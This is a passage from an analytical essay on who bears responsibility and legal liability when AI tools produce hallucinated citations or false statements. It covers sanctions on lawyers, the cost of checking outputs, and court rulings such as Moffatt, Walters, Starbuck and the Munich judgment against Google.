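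In the first of the judgment's two cases, a very junior barrister had cited five non-existent decisions for a man who needed housing. She denied using AI to prepare them and gave no coherent explanation of where they came from. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. The High Court referred her to her regulator, and also referred the law centre's solicitor, who had done too little after the other side warned him that the decisions didn't exist. The judges found no fault with the paralegal, who had passed the warnings on to both the barrister and the solicitor.

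In the second case, a client with an £89.4 million claim did his own legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor copied it without checking. They put 45 citations before the court, and 18 were to cases that don't exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading them. The High Court found it "extraordinary that the lawyer was relying on the client" for legal research, and referred the solicitor to his regulator as well.

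This duty is stricter than the rule of checking an answer only when the likely loss outweighs the effort of checking. It has no exception for common questions or for models with good test results. This is easier to defend for professionals than for people acting for themselves. A lawyer who decides case by case whether to check may consider only their own loss, and can't tell from the wording which answers are doubtful. The judges also rejected a tribunal's suggestion that asking the tool not to answer when unsure would materially reduce the risk. Some models have since become much better at abstaining, but a user who hasn't seen tests on similar questions still can't tell whether a particular model will abstain when unsure.

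American guidance leaves more room for judgement. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024 applied lawyers' existing duties of competence, confidentiality, communication and candour to generative tools. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task.

Some people don't know that they are passing on a model's output. The barrister in the housing case said she might have used AI summaries at the top of a search results page without realizing what they were. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary case in the High Court, and that it understood the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the passage quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026),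 a post on the Irish blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution. A duty to check the source works better here than a duty to check AI output, because it doesn't require the lawyer to recognize AI text.

### How many cases there are, and what happens to the lawyers

Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026 (Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). He logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin thinks better models and tools explain most of the decline, and he doesn't consider invented citations a major problem. The latest figures may still rise as he finds more decisions. In Britain, a separate tracker reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October (Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

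These counts don't show how common the problem is, because Charlotin includes only cases in which a court discussed the use of AI. Sobel, Liu and Park searched directly for invented citations in millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid citations, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). One explanation they offer is that humans are bad at citation too. AI may have drawn judges' attention to carelessness that was already there.

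If so, the duty shouldn't depend on where an error came from. The Nebraska Supreme Court took this view on 4 December 2026, after a lawyer cited two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal. She admitted she hadn't checked them properly, but said that no generative AI had written that part of the brief. The court didn't determine where the cases came from. It repeated that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

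A judge at the US Court of International Trade seems to have given the origin of the errors more weight. He decided not to sanction three lawyers after they convinced him that their "outlandish" errors were editing mistakes and not AI inventions, though he criticized their sloppiness (Law360's *Trade Court Spares Attys Sanctions Over 'Outlandish' Errors*). An editing mistake can garble a reference that somebody did look up, whereas an invented case usually means that nobody looked. This is a reason to blame a lawyer less for an editing mistake, but the garbled reference may mislead the court just as badly.

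Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the American part of the database in October 2026. Of 1,492 entries, 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. The database records a professional sanction in 116 of the 587, or about a fifth. In the 158 entries that list a sum of money, the median was $3,000 and the largest about $110,000, though some sums include the other side's legal fees.

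The orders that Vaquill summarizes suggest that lawyers' behaviour after the error affects the penalty:

| Case | What the lawyers did once they knew of the problem | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | Didn't tell the court, and falsely blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served and the rest on probation |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | Were less than forthcoming | $2,500, which the court would probably have reduced for more candour |
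| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | Filed a correction without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |

Punishing the lawyer doesn't always protect the client. The Nebraska court struck out the arguments attached to the fictitious cases, so the person appealing lost those arguments. A federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). His client, like the accountant's, bore part of the consequences of someone else's failure to check.

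### When the rules are clear and nobody follows them

A firm can have good rules and still file an invented citation. On 18 April 2026 the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion that contained AI hallucinations. Its letter, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), describes the safeguards that failed. Lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and the firm tracks whether they do. In training they learn to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual requires them to check every answer and citation independently.

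Whoever prepared the motion didn't follow these rules. The firm has a separate procedure for reviewing citations, but the reviewers missed the invented material and other errors that seem to have been at least partly human. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found the problem. The filing firm's list of corrections runs to three pages. Many of them concern page numbers and quotations in cases that do exist, so a reviewer who confirmed only that each case was real would have missed them.

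The letter doesn't explain why the checks failed. Time may have been short, since this was an emergency motion, or each group may have expected the other to find the errors. Training wasn't enough to protect the doctors in Pakistan from a model's errors either. The judges in *Ayinde* also found written guidance insufficient, and warned heads of chambers and managing partners that courts would ask in future what practical measures they had taken.

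Seeing an error firsthand may do more than a warning to get people to check outputs. In a survey of 380 law students, those who had come across invented citations reported checking more often (*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 2026). But these are self-reports, and students who check more will also find more invented citations. A firm could instead require whoever checks a citation to copy the supporting passage into a file, which they can't do without opening the case.

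### Consultants and researchers

Consultants vouch for their reports much as lawyers vouch for their briefs, but no opposing side has to read a consultant's report. Deloitte gave the Australian government a partial refund in 2025 for a report that contained invented references. In June 2026 TechRadar reported that KPMG had published a study of AI that was full of hallucinations (Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI...*, 2026). A firm that gives a refund acknowledges that the customer didn't get the careful work it paid for, but the refund does nothing for people affected by a policy based on the report. They are in the same position as the accountant's client.

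Invented references also appear in research papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Its estimate, intended to be conservative, is that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 references to works that don't exist. Most of the affected papers contain only a few. These references are especially common in papers by small teams and early-career researchers, and they tend to credit scholars who are already prominent. Preprint sites and journals catch only a fraction of them.

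Journals hold human authors responsible for what they publish. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires an author to be accountable for all aspects of the work, including its accuracy. A language model can't be accountable, so Nature and Science don't accept one as an author, as Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues explain in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023). But a rule about who is accountable has little effect if nobody looks up the references. An invented reference is one of the easiest errors for software to detect, so journals that rely entirely on their authors' diligence are passing up a simple check.

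### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Professionals who check everything may spend as much time checking as the model saves them, a worry that legal scholar Yuvaraj calls the "verification-value paradox." *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites evidence for both parts of this worry. In one study, language models helped law students draft documents faster. In another, 85% of the public defenders interviewed doubted that AI could reliably verify research.

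An estimate with invented figures shows when the paradox holds. Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to prepare a brief that cites 20 cases, including three hours to find the cases and four to read them (12 minutes each). If a model finds the cases and writes a draft, the lawyer spends one hour instructing it and editing the text, which saves nine hours if the lawyer checks nothing. A lawyer who checks the output also confirms that each case exists (one minute each), reads all 20, and spends an hour looking for important cases that the model missed. The last column assumes that five of the model's cases are useless and the lawyer has to find and read replacements.

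| Task | Without the model | With the model and full checks | The same, with five useless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cases | 3 h | – | 45 min |
| Writing, or instructing and editing | 3 h | 1 h | 1 h |
| Confirming that the cases exist | – | 20 min | 20 min |
| Reading the cases | 4 h | 4 h | 5 h |
| Looking for missed cases | – | 1 h | 1 h |
| Total | 10 h | 6 h 20 min | 8 h 5 min |

Checking the 20 cases takes more than half of the nine hours the model saves, but the lawyer still saves 3 hours and 40 minutes. Each useless case reduces that saving by 21 minutes, so five would leave just under two hours and 11 would eliminate it. Most of the checking time goes to reading that a careful lawyer would have done anyway. A lawyer who skips the checks saves all nine hours, mainly by not reading the cases, and puts the client at risk.

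The paradox is much stronger in the deadline case. Looking up a published date takes about a minute, and checking the assistant's answer requires the same lookup, so an accountant who checks every such answer would save time by not asking the assistant. A model saves time when an answer is harder to find or write than to confirm, as with a search through thousands of judgments for one useful passage.

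The non-profit Free Law Project offers free tools that compare citations with real court records (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). These tools could shorten the 20 minutes in the table, but the four hours of reading are harder to avoid, because a real case may not support the claim. Lawyers who buy a specialist product still have a duty to check its output. Of the 117 entries for American lawyers in which Vaquill found a named tool, roughly 30 to 40 involved products sold to lawyers.

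A court rule can settle only part of what people owe when they use or pass on an output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to court rules that requires people to verify that the authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited". This is a sensible minimum for courts to enforce, but a client who pays for advice can also expect the lawyer to have read the cases.

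### Blame without credit

Suppose the assistant had given the right date and the accountant had passed it on unchecked. The client would have filed on time, but the accountant would hardly have deserved praise. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that generative models create this asymmetry between credit and blame. We can deserve blame for a bad result simply because we were careless, but we deserve credit for a good one only if we put in effort, showed talent or made a sacrifice. A student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT can therefore deserve blame for its errors but no credit for its insights.

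They also expect "achievement gaps" at work. If people mostly supervise models, nobody will be able to claim some useful results as an achievement, while the supervisors remain responsible for the failures. That job seems unattractive, and the arrangement gives people a reason to hide their use of AI so that they get credit for the good results. Porsdam Mann and colleagues want authors to disclose whether, how and why they used a language model. They followed their own advice and reported that they had used ChatGPT to help them brainstorm.

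Their argument applies to deliberate or careless errors, so it doesn't make users responsible for every bad output. An accountant who checked properly but was misled by an error on the tax authority's own page wouldn't deserve blame. The asymmetry between credit and blame also isn't unique to AI. Someone who copies a date from a printed calendar gets no credit if it is right and may deserve blame if it is wrong.

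Checking also takes effort and skill. The lawyer who reads 20 cases and finds that five are useless deserves credit, even if a model wrote every sentence of the draft. The asymmetry is therefore greatest for people who pass on outputs untouched, and it shrinks as they take more care. An employer who wants careful staff could give them credit for the errors they catch, since these don't show in the finished work.

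### Is the last human a scapegoat?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system and its makers at the expense of the nearest human.

The legal record gives some support to this worry. Of the database's 587 entries for American lawyers, 466 don't name an AI tool, so readers know which lawyer failed but not whose product generated the fake case. In the deadline case, if everyone focuses on the accountant's failure to check, the software firm has less reason to improve the assistant.

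One reply is that clients pay professionals to vouch for their answers. The client could have asked a chatbot at almost no cost, but paid an accountant because an accountant is supposed to know the answer or find it out. An accountant who could disown any answer that came from a model would be charging for a service without providing it.

Professionals also usually have more control than Elish's term suggests. A person supervising a self-driving car may have a second or two to prevent a crash. The accountant couldn't control what the assistant wrote, but nothing would have gone wrong until the email went out, so there was time to open a web page and check the text before deciding whether to vouch for it.

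The reply is weaker for employees who can't decide how much time to spend on a check. If a practice expects an assistant accountant to answer 60 tax questions an hour, the assistant can't look up each date, and the partners who set that target are mainly to blame. Courts have some ways to take this into account. In *Mata*, the firm had to share the penalty because American rules normally make a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations. In *Ayinde*, the judges asked the regulator to look into the supervision of the junior barrister.

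In a Delaware case, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors anyway (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). This seems a fair way to treat the last person to handle a document when he had little control over it. He still had to answer for the brief, but the penalty went to the people who had had time to check it.

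Blaming the accountant also doesn't excuse the software firm. Elish's worry is most serious when a company designs its product to rely on users to catch errors, knowing that most won't.

### People who can't check

Most people who ask a model for advice aren't professionals. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 firsthand accounts on Reddit of using AI for legal problems, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority described checking the advice, for example by comparing several models or by asking other Reddit users before acting, but far more didn't mention any check. Some people may have checked without saying so, but the study concludes that they acted on the advice because it sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them. It also warns that verification is shifting to the people least able to do it.

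Lay people who risk only their own money don't owe it to anyone else to check an output. A shop owner who files late because of a chatbot has been unlucky or unwise, but hasn't wronged anybody. That changes when lay people submit an output to a court, because the other side has to spend time and money dealing with it. Most entries in Charlotin's database concern people who represent themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer.

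The appendix to *Ayinde* describes a taxpayer who appealed against a penalty for failing to report a capital gain. She gave the tribunal nine fake decisions to support her case, which she said had come from a friend in a solicitor's office. When the tribunal asked whether an AI system had produced them, she said it was possible but couldn't see that it made any difference. She then asked how anyone could know that the tax authority's cases were real. She hadn't heard of the free public websites that carry the judgments.

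Her question was reasonable for somebody who didn't know about those websites. It would be unfair to blame her for skipping a check she didn't know how to make, at least until somebody had explained it to her. A court could explain it on the appeal form, with a link to the official database and an instruction to attach a copy of every case cited. Anyone who tried to attach an invented decision would then discover the problem before the other side did.

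Finding a case is much easier than judging whether it supports an argument, which few people without legal training can do reliably. Another British taxpayer used AI to prepare his arguments and cited several genuine cases, but the tribunal found that none supported his points. He could have confirmed in a few minutes that the cases existed and still not noticed the problem. We can fairly expect lay people to make the checks they can, to say that an argument came from an AI tool if they can't judge it themselves, and to withdraw a case once someone shows them that it doesn't exist. A lawyer who did only this would fall well short of the standard in *Ayinde*.

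## How have courts divided the liability?

Courts hold lawyers and litigants responsible for filing invented cases. The companies whose products generated the cases are usually not parties to those proceedings, but other people have sued such companies directly. Judges have mostly decided liability, a legal duty to compensate for harm or to stop causing it, under negligence and defamation rules that long predate language models. Few of these lawsuits have reached a final judgment. The outcome depends a good deal on whether the person harmed was a customer who believed an answer or someone an answer described falsely.

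### A customer misled by an airline's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket immediately and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page stating that the airline gave no such refunds after the trip. Air Canada refused to pay, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

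The tribunal treated the answer from Air Canada's chatbot as a negligent misrepresentation. To prove this, a customer has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly gave them wrong information, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read the page the chatbot linked to, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not.

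Air Canada also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The decision depended on who ran the website, not on how the software worked, so it matters little that the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT and may not have involved a language model.

The accountant in the deadline case is in a weaker position than Moffatt. Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares, which it was best placed to know. The accountant asked a software firm about a deadline that the tax authority sets, and a court would expect a professional to know where to look it up. Decisions of the tribunal that decided Moffatt's case also don't bind other courts.

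### People whom a model describes falsely

A person whom a model describes falsely has usually not used the model or agreed to its terms. Defamation law protects their reputation, but in the United States they normally have to prove fault as well as falsity. A private person must show at least negligence, while a public figure must show "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

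Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. ChatGPT had made up the accusation. The journalist had seen warnings about errors, soon found that the claim was false and never published it. In May 2025 a Georgia court decided *Walters v. OpenAI* in the company's favour without a trial.

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a later Delaware case, Judge Adams (2026) discussed how Google's lawyers read the Georgia decision. They read it as applying an objective test, whether the output in its context would have misled a reasonable reader, and a subjective test, whether the actual reader believed it. Walters failed both. He had also argued that OpenAI acted with actual malice because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool and knew that it could hallucinate. The Georgia court wanted evidence about this particular output,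 and he had none "that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" it would probably be false.

A developer's knowledge of its model's error rate therefore does little to prove actual malice. *Walters* was also an easy case for OpenAI because the only known reader, a journalist, didn't believe the output. It is a poor guide to cases where readers do believe the output.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says it lost customers this way. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but the state had never sued it. Wolf River sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025.

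Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had cited several sources for the story, but according to the complaint, none of them contained it. One customer ended a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that the claims were false. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Reason's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the case stronger than earlier similar ones because Wolf River doesn't appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses. In January 2026, the latest step reported, a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. The judge did not rule on whether Google is liable.

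### What changes once somebody complains

Earlier complaints are central to conservative activist Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google over 22 outputs from August to October 2025 (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)). The outputs linked him to sexual assaults, a criminal record and the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Google doesn't contend that any of them are true. Starbuck had previously brought and dropped a similar case against Meta.

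Starbuck says he first complained publicly about Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, in December 2023, and that a Google employee then corresponded with him about it. He also says Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The earliest of the 22 outputs dates from 14 August.

On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a Delaware judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether success is possible, so the decision doesn't mean that Google defamed anyone. Adams had not seen the letters, but they might have listed the same falsehoods and reached people who could have corrected them but did nothing, which would be evidence of actual malice. Starbuck will eventually have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the individuals responsible at Google knew the statements were false or were reckless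 about whether they were true, not just that the company had received a letter.

Two of Starbuck's other allegations come from the chatbot's own output, which stated that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck was calling its AI unreliable while asking the court to rely on its output. Adams replied that she could not assume, at this stage, that all of the AI's output was false. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, repeats her word "sensational" to describe the idea of using a chatbot's own output to prove malice.

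Adams applied a very low standard, and these statements shouldn't meet a higher one without support from Google's own records. A chatbot doesn't normally have access to logs of its conversations with other people, and it can't report its developers' motives unless somebody has given it that information. The letters are much better evidence because both sides can produce copies and prove the dates.

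James Keene, whose work as an FBI informant inspired the television series *Black Bird*, makes a similar argument about notice. He alleges that AI Overviews described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. A federal court in Illinois let his claim proceed in September 2026 (Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026)). According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his new complaint alleges that he told Google about the error within days, that Google apologized privately, and that other false statements about him still appeared in September 2026. As of that report, Google had not responded to the new complaint, and Keene had not proved his allegations.

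Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act broadly protects American websites from liability for information that somebody else provides, such as users' posts. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discussed why it does not protect AI-generated content. Nobody else wrote the sentence about Starbuck, so Google can't point to another author. In its motion to dismiss his case, Google didn't rely on Section 230, and it accepted for the sake of argument that an AI output can be defamatory.

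### The Munich judgment

In Germany, Google argued that it was only passing on other people's information. The regional court LG München I (2026) rejected this argument on 28 May 2026, in a case brought by a publishing house.

In January 2026, a search for the shop's name and the German word for "scam", a combination Google's autocomplete suggested, produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. According to the overview, customers slipped into paid subscriptions without realizing it, and the company ignored written enquiries and often changed its name to avoid being traced. The overview also advised readers on how to respond to the company's bills. Six days later, another overview added a claim about unexpected charges for "Premium Gold packages" after telephone calls. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about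 a different company, and it didn't mention the publishers. The system had apparently mixed them up with another company.

The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to the email address they had used, so the lawyers resubmitted it through Google's online form. On 10 February the search still produced very similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

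German law distinguishes between those who directly cause an infringement and those who only contribute to one. An ordinary search engine is a contributor, so it has to act only after somebody points out an obvious violation. Google claimed the same status for its overviews. It also argued that the complaints hadn't shown an obvious violation, because Google couldn't know whether the publishers had links to the other companies.

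The judges held Google directly responsible. The overview answered the question in its own words and structure, from the opening "Yes" to the advice at the end. Above all, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges reasoned that Google had introduced the AI and alone had influence over its algorithms, so it had to accept the results as its own statements.

Whether a machine can assert anything therefore made no difference to the publishers' claim, but it did affect Google's defence. Some of the sentences, such as the one about "dubious business practices", counted legally as opinions, which German law protects strongly. The judges held Google responsible for these statements as if it had made them itself, but gave the protection less weight because the opinions came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction.

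Google could not rely on the existing protections for search engines either. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2018 that search engines need not check websites in advance, because nobody could use the internet without them and they have no contact with the websites' authors. LG München I found that neither reason applied. The ordinary list of links already makes the internet usable, so an overview is an optional extra, and Google can compare its own sentences with the pages they are based on without contacting anyone.

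A 2013 ruling on autocomplete held Google responsible for its suggestions only once it knew of a possible violation. The Munich judges thought an overview went well beyond autocomplete, since it gives users an answer instead of suggesting a question. The EU's Digital Services Act protects companies that host other people's material, but it didn't protect Google from liability for text its own system had composed.

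The judges also saw that these protections would leave the publishers with nobody to sue. They couldn't sue the law firm, because its article never mentioned them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, it could ignore any falsehood that took effort to recognize. This is a legal version of the responsibility gap, and the judges closed it by deciding whose statement the overview was, without asking who deserved blame.

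Google's lawyers argued at the hearing that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers when passers-by read only the front page. The overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so most users had no reason to look further. A summary would also lose much of its value if people had to open every link to check it.

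Google also pointed to online reviews in which customers complained about undelivered subscriptions and unfriendly service. The judges replied that reviews by unknown users don't prove that a claim is true, and that Google had to prove the most damaging factual claims. Google argued as well that there was no danger of repetition because the text no longer appeared. The judges rejected this because Google hadn't given a legally binding promise to stop and couldn't rule out that its algorithms would produce the same claims again.

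The judges wrote that Google might only have to check an overview after a complaint. They didn't have to decide this, because the publishers had complained twice and Google still hadn't compared the overview with the law firm's article, which would have shown that the article was about someone else. A company that corrected such an error within a day of the first complaint might therefore fare better.

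The judgment is also an interim order, and it awards the publishers no damages. Google must stop making the listed claims and risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers lost on two points and must pay a fifth of the court costs. One point concerned the claim that they worked with a debt collector, which the judges didn't consider damaging enough to put the burden of proof on Google. On 12 June Google said it would appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" rather than the way AI Overviews work in general (Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*).

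Other German courts have reached related conclusions. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists a Hamburg ruling on something a chatbot made up and decisions from Frankfurt and Hamm based on competition law. The Hamm case can still go to the Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public "now owns what that system says". That may prove right, but a regional court's interim order can't establish a rule that broad, particularly while the Federal Court of Justice has yet to decide.

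### Warnings, fault and foreseeability

The rulings are hard to rank from lenient to strict because the courts decided different questions at different stages of litigation. The table compares the four most important rulings.

| Case | Result | Warnings and chances to check | Fault required | What the company could have known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* (British Columbia) | Damages for the customer | A link to the correct page didn't excuse the airline | Lack of reasonable care | What its own fare rules were |
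| *Walters* (Georgia) | Judgment for OpenAI | Warnings and the reader's disbelief helped OpenAI | At least negligence | That errors happen, but not this one |
| *Starbuck* (Delaware) | The case continues | Undecided, with no evidence yet of what users saw | Actual malice | Possibly the specific falsehoods, from his letters |
| Munich | Interim order to stop | Links didn't excuse Google, and the text showed no sign of unreliability | None | That its text didn't match its sources, at least after the complaint |

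Under American defamation law, a company can cite a warning to argue that reasonable readers wouldn't have taken the output as fact, or that the company wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Google made the first argument in Illinois in January 2026, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026), and both arguments in Delaware. For either to work, a court has to know what the warning said and whether the readers saw it. Bot Mutiny reports that the judge in Keene's case treated the presence of a disclaimer as a disputed fact. Adams declined to rely on warnings that weren't in evidence and noted that Delaware law doesn't require a plaintiff to prove that anyone believed the statement.

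If Wolf River's customers canceled contracts because of an AI Overview, they evidently took it as fact despite any warning they saw. Their reaction wouldn't settle what a reasonable reader would have done, but a company that promotes a feature as a quick way to get answers will find it hard to argue that only unreasonable people believe those answers.

### Why unpredictable errors matter under one rule and not another

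A company is liable under a fault-based rule only if it was careless or worse, but under a strict rule it is liable for harm its product or conduct causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The choice of rule therefore determines who pays for the unpredictable errors that occur even when everyone is careful.

Suppose the software firm's assistant gives 10,000 filing dates a year, 1% of them are false, and each false date costs a client $200. Clients lose $20,000 a year. For $8,000 a year, the firm could have the assistant look up each date on the tax authority's website, which would prevent 80 of the 100 errors. No reasonable precaution would catch the other 20.

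A firm that skips the lookup is careless, so under the fault rule it owes $16,000 in compensation for the 80 preventable errors. With the lookup, it spends $8,000 and owes nothing. Under the strict rule, it pays $20,000 without the lookup and $12,000 with it ($8,000 for the lookup and $4,000 for the remaining errors). The lookup therefore saves the firm $8,000 under either rule. Clients bear the remaining $4,000 under the fault rule, while the firm pays it under the strict rule and could recover it by charging 40 cents more per date.

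The strict rule also rewards precautions that a court would not have thought of. If the firm's engineers know a $500 change that would prevent ten of the last 20 errors, the firm saves $2,000 under the strict rule by making it. Under the fault rule, the firm saves nothing unless a judge learns that the change was possible and finds that a careful firm would have made it. Clients who can't inspect the software are unlikely to prove that.

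One argument for the fault rule is that strict liability can discourage useful products. If the maker of a free assistant had to pay for every false answer, it might withdraw the assistant from small shop owners who have no other adviser. The size of the possible loss also matters, because a firm can price a $200 penalty into its product much more easily than a claim like Wolf River's.

The two kinds of rule can also coexist in one legal system. The Munich judges did not have to find Google at fault to order it to stop, because such an order prevents future harm rather than punishing past conduct. To get compensation for lost sales, the publishers would generally have to show intent or negligence under German law, and Google's slow reaction to their complaint would be important evidence.

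### A European directive and a Californian statute

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is the clearest example of a strict rule for software. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive that it replaces.

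An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. If a case is too technically complex for the injured person to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that seems likely. Makers can't contract out of this liability, so a clause that puts all use at the customer's own risk would have no effect on such a claim.

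Under the directive, a maker can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defence. A developer would have trouble using it for hallucinations, since the whole industry knows that models produce them.

Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. The directive excludes property and data used only for professional purposes, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses or damage to reputation.

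It is also unclear how far the new directive covers false answers. Its preamble says that information is not a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to apply grated horseradish to painful joints for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a health assistant gave the same advice, its maker would argue that the advice was information, while the injured person would argue that the software had malfunctioned. The injured person's argument seems better, since the assistant's purpose is to produce such answers and its maker controls how it does so, but no court has had to decide this under the new rules.

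For other losses, Europeans depend on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but in 2025 it decided to withdraw the proposal.

California has barred one defence without otherwise changing its liability law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the argument Air Canada made when it called its chatbot a separate entity. The defendant can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame someone else's carelessness.

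The forbidden defence may be hard to distinguish from the permitted one. A company can no longer argue that the model chose the date by itself, but it can still argue that no careful company could have foreseen that date. The statute therefore helps an injured person most when the company's only defence is that the model acted independently. The injured person must still prove negligence or whatever else the claim requires.

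### Could the client get the $200 back?

In most legal systems, the client's best claim is against the accountant. The two have a contract, and the accountant had a professional duty to take reasonable care over a date that anyone could look up in a minute. The client would have to show that it would have filed on time if it had known the right date, which shouldn't be difficult. The accountant couldn't avoid liability by blaming the assistant, any more than by blaming a trainee.

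The client's direct claim against the software firm is much weaker, because the client has no contract with the firm and relied only on the accountant's email. Courts in common-law countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence unless the defendant took on responsibility towards the person who lost the money. Air Canada did so towards Moffatt by answering its own customer's question. The software firm is further removed from the client, and knew neither the accountant nor the question.

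The newer rules don't change this. The European directive doesn't cover the client's loss, both because the client is a company and because the loss is purely financial. AB 316 would stop the firm from blaming the machine, but the client would still need a valid claim. The Munich ruling protects people against false statements about themselves, and "31 October" was not a statement about the client.

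After paying the client, the accountant could try to recover the money from the software firm, though the outcome would depend largely on their contract. If the firm promised dependable dates, the accountant has an argument, but terms that require users to verify every answer would weaken it. A warning also carries more weight against a professional than against an airline passenger, and a court might reduce the award because the accountant could easily have checked. The firm would face similar limits if it tried to recover the money from the developer. The law therefore tends to leave the loss with the accountant, even if the firm's design made the error likely, and few people would go to court over $200.

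### Insurers

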